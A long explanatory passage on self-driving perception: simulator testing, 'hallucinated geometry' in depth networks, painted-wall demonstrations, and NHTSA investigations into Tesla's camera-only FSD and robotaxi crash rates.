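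Gao and colleagues attribute this to their corrections, none of which told the policy to slow down. They did not test whether it could learn to brake in the simulator. Braking would have been hard to teach in AlpaSim because, in these tests, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the simulated car did. A car that stopped correctly but set off late could be hit from behind. In 31 of the 35 front collisions for which the team knew the human driver's timing, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds.

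The 0.907 is also somewhat inflated because the team used the same 433 scenes to choose the final design. As an independent check, an earlier build of Lao Siji came third in NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge*, which scored entries on private scenes. The policy also improved in two other simulators without further training. On NAVSIM, which uses real images, its score rose from 80.5 to 88.7, though some of the policy's training data came from NAVSIM's training set.

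Gao and colleagues report no test on a real road, where a policy trained in reconstructions would face the training gap. Their comparison with other planners suggests how much familiarity with a simulator can matter. Four planners that had never trained in AlpaSim each scored zero in at least half of the scenes. One of them, DrivoR, had the best score on the original NAVSIM measure but scored only 0.349 in AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such results reflect the unfamiliar images as much as the planners' ability.

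### A simulator with the driver's blind spots

Suppose a pale trailer stands across a road under a bright sky, and a car with only cameras records it. The reconstruction software misses the trailer, so the simulated images do not contain it. A camera-based driving system tested in that scene drives through the place where the trailer stood, the simulator registers no collision, and the system passes. On this argument, a camera-only company's simulator would hide the same errors that its cars make on the road.

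The software could plausibly miss the trailer, as MoGe-2 did when it mistook one for sky. Instant NuRec also relies on a network to label the sky, and paints whatever is labelled that way onto a distant backdrop. However, reconstruction software has more time than a driving system and can use later images in which the trailer is closer, so it will catch some of the trailers that the driving system misses. If it repeated half of the driving system's misses, the simulator would show half the true failure rate, which is a serious error but much better than showing no failures.

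The trailer is unlikely to vanish from the images, because the software has to reproduce the recorded pixels. The software is more likely to give those pixels the wrong depth. In NVIDIA's own experiments with Instant NuRec, removing the part of the training that compares depth with lidar made the geometry much worse but left the images almost as good. The average depth error rose from 6.9% to 10.3%, while the standard measure of image quality fell only from 29.9 to 28.9 decibels.

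So the driving system might still see a pale shape and brake. But the recorded driver presumably stopped before reaching the trailer, so a system that fails to brake will go further than the cameras did, and the simulator will have to extrapolate. A real trailer doubles in apparent size each time its distance halves. The simulated system could lose this cue, its best one, when it most needs it, because a trailer painted on a distant backdrop doesn't grow at all.

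Whether the simulator registers a collision depends on where it gets the positions of solid objects. All the clips in the NVIDIA dataset that supplies AlpaSim's scenes include lidar, and NVIDIA uses it to label vehicles automatically. If a lidar-derived box marks the trailer, driving through it counts as a crash even when the images are wrong, and an engineer can investigate. The simulation loses this independent check only if cameras supply both the images and the object positions. Fast camera-only reconstruction makes that arrangement cheap for any company with a large fleet. Tesla would be exposed to this problem if it no longer uses lidar even as a reference, as Musk's 2024 post implies, and has no other independent measurement.

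Lidar can also make a simulated test circular. If the lidar got no echo from a glass wall, the wall may also be missing from the UniSim scene built from that recording, and a lidar-based car could then pass a test that it would fail at the real wall.

The most direct remedy is to check reconstructions against a sensor that was not used to build them. A camera-only company could put lidar on a small test fleet and look for places where the laser hit something but the reconstruction has no surface. An average score is not enough, because it does not separate scattered misses, which matter little, from a cluster that could be a vehicle. In UniSim, 99.6% of real lidar points had a simulated counterpart. In a 100,000-point scan, the other 0.4% would be 400 points, more than the OT128 would place on the back of a car 50 metres away.

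Engineers can also insert objects whose positions they already know, so the simulator registers a collision whether or not any network has recognised the object. In *The ultimate driving test for AI* (2025), Urtasun describes a version of this in which Waabi's truck drives on a real test track while software adds virtual vehicles and pedestrians to its live camera and lidar data within milliseconds. The test therefore doesn't rely on a simulation of the truck's brakes and steering. It still depends on how accurately the simulator renders the virtual objects, including the effects of glare and haze. Yang and colleagues listed lighting and weather among the things that UniSim did not yet model explicitly.

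A real trailer on a test track avoids that problem, because real light reaches the cameras. Urtasun objects that track tests are slow, hard to repeat and limited to a few props, and that many dangerous situations are too risky to stage. These objections are much weaker for a parked trailer than for a crowd of pedestrians. Driving toward the trailer a few dozen times under different skies would also test the simulator. Engineers could reconstruct each drive from the camera images and check whether the driving system first detects the trailer at the same distance in the simulator as on the track.

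## Hallucinated geometry: invented, missing and misplaced surfaces

Hallucinated geometry is a surface or free space that a model reports but the physical scene does not contain. One example is a trailer that reconstruction software treats as part of the sky, so that it reports free space where the trailer is. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) defines a 3D hallucination more narrowly, as depth variation that a network predicts on a flat or gently curved surface. That definition covers a false bump in the road but not a missing trailer, which is more dangerous for a car.

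### Where the definition stops

The wide definition includes every distance error, since a wall reported at 40.1 metres instead of 40 is a surface that isn't there. A useful definition covers only errors that are large enough to affect driving and that neighbouring pixels share, so that they form a false surface or gap. This separates hallucination from random noise, which largely averages out.

A hallucination is an error that remains after the best single correction to the whole scene, so a wrong overall scale does not count as one. If a network makes every distance 10% too long, a pedestrian 20 metres away appears at 22 metres and a wall 40 metres away appears at 44. This error could cause a crash, but dividing every distance by 1.1 corrects it.

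A wrong label can leave the geometry intact. If a network labels a horse as a motorcycle but puts it in the right place, the planner may predict its movements badly but still has an obstacle to avoid. False lidar returns can have the same effect on the road as a hallucination, but they have a physical cause, whereas a hallucination depends on what the network learned. For example, a ghost object behind a window comes from light that reached the sensor by an unexpected path, which engineers can model.

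### Five kinds and their consequences

| Kind | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented obstacle | A chalk drawing becomes a bump in the road | Needless braking or swerving |
| Erased obstacle | A trailer becomes sky | No braking, and a collision at full speed |
| Displaced surface | A lorry 64 metres away appears at 79 metres | Late braking, or early braking if the lorry appears too near |
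| Object kept after it has gone | A van drives off but its old position stays filled | Braking or waiting for empty space |
| Guessed hidden shape | The network fills in a clear road behind a parked van | Too much speed if someone is standing there |

The categories of invented, missing and misplaced surfaces overlap. A network that places a trailer at 60 metres when it is 30 metres away has erased it from one place and invented it in another, and classifying it as sky amounts to placing it infinitely far away. For planning, the direction of the error matters more than its category, because a surface that appears too far away makes unsafe space look free, while one that appears too near makes usable space look blocked.

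Errors that mark free space as occupied are usually less serious, but they can still cause crashes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the one in front brakes hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car travels 45 metres before it begins to slow. Even if it then brakes just as hard, it will hit the first car. Drivers call this needless braking "phantom braking", although hallucinated geometry is only one possible cause.

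Lingering objects are a side effect of memory. A network that keeps features from earlier moments, as DVGT-2 does, could use them to track a cyclist who passes behind a lorry. At 5 m/s, the cyclist might be hidden behind a 10-metre lorry for two seconds. A network whose memory lasts one second may erase the cyclist while they are still there, but one whose memory lasts four may keep showing them in the road after they have turned off.

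### Why a false surface can look convincing

DVGT outputs a position for every pixel, even where the image provides little evidence. The result depends on how well each possible scene would explain the pixels and on how common that kind of scene was in training. In the notation of probability,

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

Suppose that in the training images, 999 out of every 1,000 pale, plain patches above the horizon were sky and one was the side of a trailer. A new patch has a faint seam, which is 20 times as likely on a trailer as in the sky. The odds are still 999 to 20, or about 50 to 1, in favour of sky. Training rewards outputs that agree with this calculation, though the network doesn't carry it out explicitly. This bias towards sky is hard to notice in testing because sky is nearly always the right answer.

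The training loss affects what depth errors look like. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that an object is 20 metres away and a 30% chance that it is 60 metres away. If the loss squares the error, the best output is the average, 32 metres. Averaging like this produces smeared edges that an engineer might notice. If the loss is proportional to the size of the error, the best output is 20 metres, which has an expected error of 12 metres, compared with 16.8 metres for the average.

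DVGT uses a proportional point-map loss, and its term for neighbouring pixels favours sharp edges. Both are good choices for accuracy, but they encourage the network to predict a single possible geometry. When that prediction is wrong, the false surface can look as clean as a real one.

### When a guess is legitimate

Occupancy networks, like human drivers, infer that a kerb continues behind a parked car. The same process produces both correct and incorrect inferences, but only the incorrect ones are hallucinations. The system can't distinguish them until the hidden area comes into view.

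A more practical rule is that the car may act on a guess if it would still be safe should the guess turn out to be wrong. Suppose a parked van hides a spot 10 metres ahead from which a child could step out. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² of braking used in the earlier lorry example, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 32 km/h and about 21 metres from 50 km/h. A planner that accepts a guess that the space behind the van is empty could keep driving at 50 km/h, while one that treats the space as unknown would slow down.

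Treating all the space hidden behind a van as filled would be too cautious, because the car might never pass the van. The 3D scene therefore needs to mark hidden space as unknown, and the planner needs to choose a speed that takes the unknown space into account.

### Drawings that become bumps

To study invented surfaces, Nguyen and colleagues collected 468 photographs of chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements that look three-dimensional. About 80% are outdoor scenes, and about 40% have real people or objects on or near the illusion. The team outlined each illusion by hand, excluding real objects, and made four crops of every photograph, which gave 1,872 pairs of full and cropped views. A good network should produce the same smooth surface in both views.

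The team had no measured depths for these scenes, so they scored the shape of each prediction. On a smooth surface, depth changes steadily from pixel to pixel, so a − 2b + c is close to zero for three neighbouring depths a, b and c. Depths of 10, 11 and 12 give 0, while 10, 11 and 10 give −2, which indicates a bend. The score adds up the largest tenth of the absolute values inside the outline and combines the results from the full and cropped views.

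All six depth models the team tested (Depth Anything, Depth Pro, Marigold, DepthFM, ZoeDepth and MiDaS) produced false structure. Scores ranged from 460 for one version of Depth Anything to 2,083 for DepthFM. For comparison, the team used an image-editing model to remove the illusions from four scenes. The originals scored about 861 and the edited versions about 54, or at most 65 with mild noise added.

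The difference is large, but it comes from only 16 crops. Removing a drawing probably also removes much of its contrast, so busy texture could account for part of the response. A scrambled pattern in the same colours would have been a better control.

The score also doesn't measure the size of an invented shape, because the software first stretches the depths inside each outline to a common range. A high score could come from a bump 2 centimetres or 2 metres tall. A model can also score better by giving a wrong answer. The largest outdoor version of Depth Anything V2 scored better than the smaller ones partly because it replaced some drawings with smooth patches that didn't match the real surface. A smaller version often turned a drawing into a patch at one constant distance, like a board standing in the road.

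Newer networks were not always better. The general-purpose versions of Depth Anything V2 scored between 881 and 1,007, about twice the first generation's scores. On difficult images, V2 gave false shapes sharper detail, so the improvement that sharpens real objects seems to sharpen invented ones too.

Cropping out the surrounding context also generally made the false structure stronger. In one street scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly showed a flat road when given the whole image but produced large obstacles when given only the part with the drawing. A driving camera normally has the wide view, so the cropped results probably overstate the everyday risk, although traffic or dirt on the lens can hide the same context.

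### What the repair changes

Nguyen and colleagues also repaired the large version of Depth Anything V2. They kept one copy of the network unchanged and added about 4 million trainable parameters to another. Inside an illusion, the training penalised bends and pulled the surface towards planes fitted to the pixels just outside the illusion. Elsewhere, it penalised differences from the unchanged copy. The score fell by 94%, from 994.6 to 58.64, and the measure of disagreement between full and cropped views fell by 87%. The method worked less well on other networks, cutting Marigold's score by 44% and ZoeDepth's by 43%, from 589 to 335.

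A network could also get a low score by flattening everything. When the team retrained the network's image encoder without these safeguards, the score fell even further, to 27.85, but the network correctly identified the nearer of two points in an image only 58.5% of the time, little better than chance. The repaired network was right 96.1% of the time, so it kept most of its general ability.

The remaining concern for driving is that a network trained to flatten false bumps will also flatten real ones, which could cause a collision instead of needless braking. The team has not yet tested the repaired network on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps.

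### Pictures, screens and glass

A second viewpoint can reveal that a picture is flat, because everything in it shifts as a single plane. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. Their dataset covers almost 3,000 scenes with five types of illusion: paintings on walls or floors, printed pictures, video replayed on screens, holograms and mirrors. The real-world test set has 617 frames from 72 scenes of paintings, pictures and screens. A lidar depth camera supplied the reference distances.

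| Method | Input | Relative error | Pixels with disparity off by more than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, metric version | One image | 0.52 | 93% |
| The same, with scale and offset corrected | One image | 0.17 | 57% |
| Depth Pro, with scale and offset corrected | One image | 0.09 | 45% |
| VGGT | Several images | 0.13 | 53% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 0.04 | 24% |
| Yao and colleagues' fused method | Stereo pair | 0.03 | 27% |

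Comparing the two results for Depth Anything V2 distinguishes errors in scale from errors in shape. Correcting the scale and offset with the reference depths removes about two-thirds of the relative error, and most of the rest probably comes from errors in shape.

VGGT's result is more worrying for self-driving cars because the network can compare several views, yet it did much worse than ordinary stereo matching. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues. DVGT comes from the same line of research and uses VGGT's point-map loss, so it may have the same weakness. A network given images from more cameras and moments may still fail to use them when they contradict a familiar appearance.

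Stereo matching also has trouble with glass and mirrors. On Booster, a dataset with many transparent and shiny objects, RAFT-Stereo's disparity was off by more than 2 pixels on 13% of non-transparent pixels and 68% of transparent ones. The detail visible in a pane of glass often belongs to something behind it or reflected in it. If a mirror is 5 metres away and reflects an object 5 metres in front of it, both cameras see the object as if it were 10 metres away. The software can match the reflection perfectly between the two images and still miss the mirror. This error is closer to a lidar ghost than to a hallucination, because the computed distance matches the path that real light took.

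The fused method produces one depth map by stereo matching and another from a single image, then gives both to a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Prompts about reflective and transparent materials help the model identify where stereo is likely to fail. The method scales the single-image depths to match the trusted stereo depths and blends the two.

On Booster, this reduced the share of bad pixels to 10% on non-transparent surfaces but only to 57% on transparent ones, the best result of the methods tested. On the team's own illusions, the method did no better than good stereo matching. Nguyen and colleagues add that the language model requires a lot of extra computation, a serious drawback in a car that needs many updates a second.

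### Trailers labelled as sky

Street art is rare on most roads, but similar errors occur in ordinary driving images. While preparing DVGT's training labels, Zuo and colleagues identified five patterns of failure:

- **Plain surfaces:** MoGe-2, the depth network behind the labels, occasionally classified large plain surfaces such as truck trailers as sky.
- **Flat patterns:** It gave false depth to complex flat patterns such as billboards.
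- **Bad exposure:** Over- or underexposed images led to erratic depths.
- **Blur:** Fast driving and camera shake made the depths less accurate.
- **Poor alignment:** Where lidar points were too few or too bunched together, the software could calculate a badly wrong scale and offset.

The trailers are examples of erased obstacles, and the billboards are everyday versions of the illusions in *The 3D Mirage*. Poor alignment produces a wrong scale, which is a different kind of error. The effects of exposure and blur could be either hallucination or noise.

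Zuo and colleagues used lidar to filter out the affected images. Without it, they would have needed another independent check, as Yao and colleagues did for videos from the web. Depth Anything V2's output was "completely wrong" on the illusions in those videos, so people marked the affected areas in about 176,000 frames. Software then replaced the false depths with a plane fitted to the surface around each illusion.

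On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on drove under a semitrailer that was turning across the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, found no record that the car had detected the truck as either a moving or a stationary object. The car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) and did not warn the driver or brake.

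The NTSB concluded that the car's collision-avoidance system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path. NHTSA's crash investigators also pointed to the crossing path and found no sign that the system had malfunctioned. The system used a camera and radar, and Tesla had designed it to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane. It could brake for an unclassified object only if both sensors detected it. The evidence does not show that the car mistook the trailer for sky.

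The viewing conditions don't settle the question either. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. Investigators recovered images from the car, but none showed the crash, so they could not check how the trailer appeared on camera. The car was also built years before networks such as DUSt3R and DVGT.

The Williston crash therefore shows what can happen when a car fails to respond to a trailer, while DVGT's label failures are evidence that a modern depth network can erase one. With the braking assumptions used earlier, a car at 74 mph needs about 95 metres to stop. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers had a clear line of sight of about 345 metres, so even a fairly late detection might have helped. In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 also hit a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between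 Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

### A road painted on a wall

If someone paints a realistic road on a wall and a network's output shows open road there, that counts as hallucinated geometry, because the free space doesn't exist. A person might make the same mistake, but that affects only how harshly to judge the network, since the car would still hit the wall.

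The painting is convincing in a single image, but the way it grows as the car approaches shows that it is flat. Between 20 metres and 10 metres from the wall, everything in the picture doubles in size, whereas a real tree 200 metres away would grow by only about 5%. Stereo would detect the wall even sooner. With the truck-mounted stereo pair described earlier, the wall has a disparity of 30 pixels at 20 metres, compared with 3 pixels for a tree 200 metres away. A camera system that fails this test has therefore missed available evidence.

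In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, filmed such a test. George (2025) reports in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* that a Lexus fitted with Luminar's lidar stopped in front of the wall and a Tesla drove through it. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) classifies the event as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody was hurt.

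The film is weak evidence about the limits of cameras. Rober used several takes, Autopilot appeared to be off in some of the footage, and Luminar promoted the video. Futurism reports that one critic accused Rober of switching Autopilot off just before impact. According to NDTV, Rober released raw footage and replied that Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before the car hit the wall, with no foot on either pedal. Rober also tested basic Autopilot, not Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software.

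Another YouTube creator, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving switched on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that an older Model Y failed to detect the wall on every run, and the driver had to brake. Futurism quotes Paul as saying that the car registered the wall only when almost touching it. A Cybertruck with newer cameras, computer and software stopped by itself every time.

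Paul's test is more informative than Rober's because it shows that a car without lidar can pass. It doesn't show which upgrades made the difference, or whether the Cybertruck used the wall's motion, its edges or its shadow. A handful of runs at one wall is also weak evidence of how a car would handle other pictures, such as a landscape printed on the back of a lorry.

### A grey animal on grey asphalt

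An animal that blends into the road tests the definition in another way. Suppose a grey animal half a metre tall and 0.8 metres long stands 40 metres ahead, and its fur differs from the asphalt by less than the camera's noise. In DVGT's reduced images, which have a focal length of about 405 pixels, the animal would be about 5 pixels tall and 8 wide, smaller than one 16-pixel patch.

A network that misses the animal will probably continue the road through the animal's pixels. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the ground, the line of sight past the top of the animal's back meets the road 60 metres away. The network would therefore place the top of the animal's back on the road, 20 metres behind its true position. The reconstruction would show a smooth road with no visible sign of an error.

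This is still a hallucination, even though the camera never recorded the evidence the network needed, because the network marked space as free where an animal is standing. If it had marked those pixels as unknown, the error would have been a blind spot, not a hallucination, and the planner could have slowed down. In a third case, the network reconstructs the raised shape correctly but labels it a plastic bag. This is a labelling error, though a planner that ignores plastic bags might still hit the animal.

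Lidar has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on contrast between the animal and the road. The OT128 could place up to about 65 points on the animal at 40 metres. If dark fur returned too little light, the lidar would report no points there, leaving a gap in the data. Software could still mistake that gap for free space, but the gap would at least be visible, whereas DVGT's point map has no such gaps.

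## What crashes and investigations show about camera-only driving

Tests on recorded images can show that a network can leave a vehicle out of its output, but not how often this happens in traffic. Crash investigations provide some evidence of how often it does. The most relevant is NHTSA's inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD), the camera-only system that Tesla sells to car owners. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it.

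### The inquiry into poor visibility

NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas on 17 October 2024 after four crashes. In each one, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a Tesla had FSD engaged when it entered an area of poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

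On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto says is required before the agency can pursue a recall. By then the agency had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, and the inquiry covered 3.2 million vehicles, including newer model years.

NHTSA's closing document for the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, with the same failures. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These additional crashes are the closest publicly documented cases to erased obstacles, although NHTSA did not report what FSD's internal scene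 contained.

Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. That could mean an earlier warning rather than an avoided crash, and Tesla made no such claim about the other six. In the document opening the new phase, NHTSA extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to analyse six more incidents.

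NHTSA believes the count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles may reflect under-reporting, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The public documents also give no mileage for FSD, so nobody outside Tesla can turn the count into a crash rate.

The third problem is that human drivers were supervising FSD, whereas a driverless car would have nobody to catch its failures. A failure by FSD leads to a crash only if the driver also fails to prevent it. Nine crashes would therefore imply about 900 failures if drivers caught 99 of every 100, or about 90 if they caught nine in ten.

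### Noticing that the cameras cannot see

Degradation detection identifies when a car's sensors no longer provide a clear enough view for driving. Tesla introduced its version in mid-2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. To be useful at Level 2, degradation detection must identify the problem early enough for the driver to act.

Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle hidden in fog. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car covers about 38 metres before braking starts and 45 metres while stopping, so the warning has to come at least 3.3 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle without braking. A warning 2.5 seconds ahead leaves 25 metres for braking, and the car hits at 17 m/s (60 km/h). With one second's warning, the car hits at full speed because the driver has not yet started to brake.

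If fog hides vehicles until they are 60 metres away, even a warning given the instant one becomes visible comes only 2.4 seconds before impact. The system therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before it can detect any obstacle. It can't rely on its list of detected objects, because that list may be the same whether the road is empty or has a car hidden in the fog.

Tesla has used at least two versions of the function, which NHTSA calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The agency has asked for their training data and classification thresholds, which suggests that both are trained classifiers. A more sensitive classifier misses less fog but gives more false alarms, and drivers will learn to ignore it if it warns them whenever the sun is low.

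In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking away from the screen can easily miss a silent alert. Tesla may have wanted to reduce nuisance warnings. NHTSA has asked the company for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety.

### Counting photons

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. Tesla has not published a technical description, but the name suggests that the network reads the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed image.

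Raw measurements could help because a camera normally discards detail when it converts them into a picture. If a sensor records 4,096 levels of brightness and the picture has 256, each picture level covers about 16 raw levels. Two surfaces that differ by 10 raw levels may therefore look identical in the picture.

Noise still limits what a camera can detect. Photons reach a pixel at random, so a pixel that receives N of them on average varies by about √N. Suppose a grey animal reflects 5% less light than the asphalt behind it. At 10,000 photons per pixel, the difference is 500 photons and the random variation is only 100. At 100 photons, the difference is 5 and the variation is 10, so a single pixel is little help in detecting the animal. Averaging the 40 or so pixels that the animal covers reduces the variation to 1.6, which makes the animal detectable. At 10 photons per pixel, the difference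 and the averaged variation are both about 0.5, so even averaging can't reliably distinguish the animal from the road.

Counting also fails where direct sun saturates a pixel. A shorter exposure prevents this but collects less light from the dark parts of the scene. Fog reduces an object's contrast exponentially with distance. In the earlier example of fog with α = 0.03 per metre, a system able to detect contrast four times fainter would see about 46 metres further. In fog or dust three times as dense, it would gain only 15 metres.

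Photon counting could therefore be a real improvement, but "eliminates" seems too strong. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature.

### "Radar Saves Us"

These questions are part of a 24-part request that NHTSA sent Tesla on 2 July 2026. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency also asked for all material related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had already given it. The agency wrote that the document appeared relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system.

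NHTSA alleges that Tesla's system fails to notice poor visibility and warn the driver, and a camera-only system could in principle do both. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in describing the request as pointing the inquiry straight at Tesla's decision to remove radar. The document's title is striking, but its contents are not public. The title also refers to radar, not lidar, which makes sense for fog.

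NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures relative speed in each. These figures may matter more for the choice of sensors, but Tesla has not given them in its public talks. The agency also asked whether 15 public statements were accurate, including Tesla's post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions".

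Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting. The deadline for the detection distances did not change. As of early December 2026, the inquiry still appears to be open. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla seems to have published the answers, and there is no sign of a recall.

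The public may never see the answers. Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response to an earlier question in the same inquiry, so there was no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla later requested confidentiality for data on 22 incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and, in March 2026, on eight more.

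### Braking for nothing

On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA announced the end of an inquiry into the opposite error, phantom braking, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency had opened the inquiry in February 2022 after complaints about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists reports about some 25,900 vehicles, nearly 4% of those investigated.

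Drivers typically described their cars slowing by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA wrote that some behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. If the software mistook shadows for obstacles, it hallucinated geometry, but the agency did not establish what the cars had detected.

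NHTSA identified no collisions, and the gaps between cars help explain why. If the car in front slows and the following driver does the same after a delay, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. A loss of 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and a delay of 1.5 seconds would reduce a 30-metre gap to about 20 metres. Drivers of the braking cars also usually pressed the accelerator before the car slowed much further, but a driverless car would have to correct the error itself.

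Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA had received 314 complaints by the time it opened the inquiry. It counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaints also rose and fell with publicity, but the drop is probably too large for publicity alone to explain. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

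This outcome supports Tesla's view that software can correct a camera system's errors without another sensor. An inquiry into Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner call a parked car, ended similarly. Electrek reports that NHTSA counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, but no injuries, and judged that six software updates had dealt with the problem.

But reducing false braking can make missed obstacles more likely. Suppose a car brakes whenever its software estimates at least a 10% probability of an obstacle. Raising the threshold to 30% stops the car braking for a shadow scored at 20%, but also for a pale trailer with the same score. No threshold can separate two objects with the same score, though better training can teach the software to score them differently. In its July letter, NHTSA asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether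 those changes had increased the number of missed detections.

### Night hours in Austin

In early October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 pm to 11 pm. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, quotes Musk as saying that the main problem with running later was "making sure that we don't run over pets when they're hard to see", such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

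Lidar, which Lambert argues is the answer, would probably help with this problem, but it does not guarantee that a car will avoid an animal. According to IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), a Waymo car killed a cat called Kit-Kat late one night in 2025, and a Tesla in robotaxi service hit a dog in Austin that September. The dog ran off, apparently unhurt. Neither case shows whether the car failed to detect the animal or detected it too late to stop.

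Musk told a user who replied to his post that visible-light cameras can work well in the dark once AI has analysed the photon counts. The visibility inquiry may not test this claim, because NHTSA treats ordinary darkness in its letter as something headlights can clear.

Tesla extended the hours again two weeks later. *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026) reported on 17 October that the service now ran until midnight and that the fleet had reached 300 cars. The service also closed at midnight when it began in June 2025, but those cars carried safety monitors, and running that late without them is harder. The change indicates that Tesla has become more confident about driving at night, but the company has released no detection figures to support that confidence.

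Limiting the hours was a sensible response to a known weakness, but it also shows that in early October Tesla did not consider its cameras good enough for every hour of the night, despite what Musk had posted about all conditions.

### Crash rates with and without lidar

*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles of Tesla robotaxi service, or one every 57,000 miles, which it put at nearly four times the human rate. Fortune (2026) put it at eight times. The difference comes entirely from the human benchmark, for which Fortune used one crash every 500,000 miles. Human drivers leave many minor scrapes unreported, so any such comparison overstates how often robotaxis crash relative to humans.

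Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids that problem but creates others. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* divides Waymo's 125 million driverless miles by 1,267 reported crashes to get one every 98,600 miles. At that rate, Tesla's cars would have had about eight crashes in 800,000 miles instead of 14. If the two fleets were equally safe, chance would produce 14 or more about 4% of the time. That is moderate evidence that Tesla's rate was higher, and it is stronger because the human monitors in Tesla's cars probably prevented some crashes. But the fleets drove in different cities, and the totals include crashes that other road users caused.

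The federal reports were not designed for such comparisons. Companies must report crashes, but not their mileage or whether a person was driving, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, by IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crashes with human crashes on surface streets, a closer match than a national average. Tesla's crash record has also had gaps. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA noted that many of Tesla's reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. According to NHTSA, Tesla blamed a data-collection fault and said it had fixed it.

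Tesla also withholds its descriptions of what happened in each crash, so readers of the public reports often can't tell whether a Tesla failed to detect an obstacle or was hit by another driver. The Washington Post sued for the records, but a federal judge ruled that crash narratives and software versions could stay confidential (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026). The judge did not accept NHTSA's case for withholding data on the operational design domain, the conditions for which a system is approved. In November, redactions also limited what Hill and Parkinson could learn about the crashes covered in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026). According to Shepardson, Tesla has also claimed confidentiality for all its answers to NHTSA about robotaxi safety, including in poor weather.

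Even complete reports would not show how much difference lidar would have made, because no otherwise identical Tesla with lidar drove the same roads. In the glare crashes, lidar might well have measured the distance to a vehicle that the cameras lost. In fog and dust, radar would have been more useful than lidar. The lidar-equipped test fleet suggested earlier for checking reconstructions could also provide this comparison, if the lidar only recorded data and did not influence the driving.

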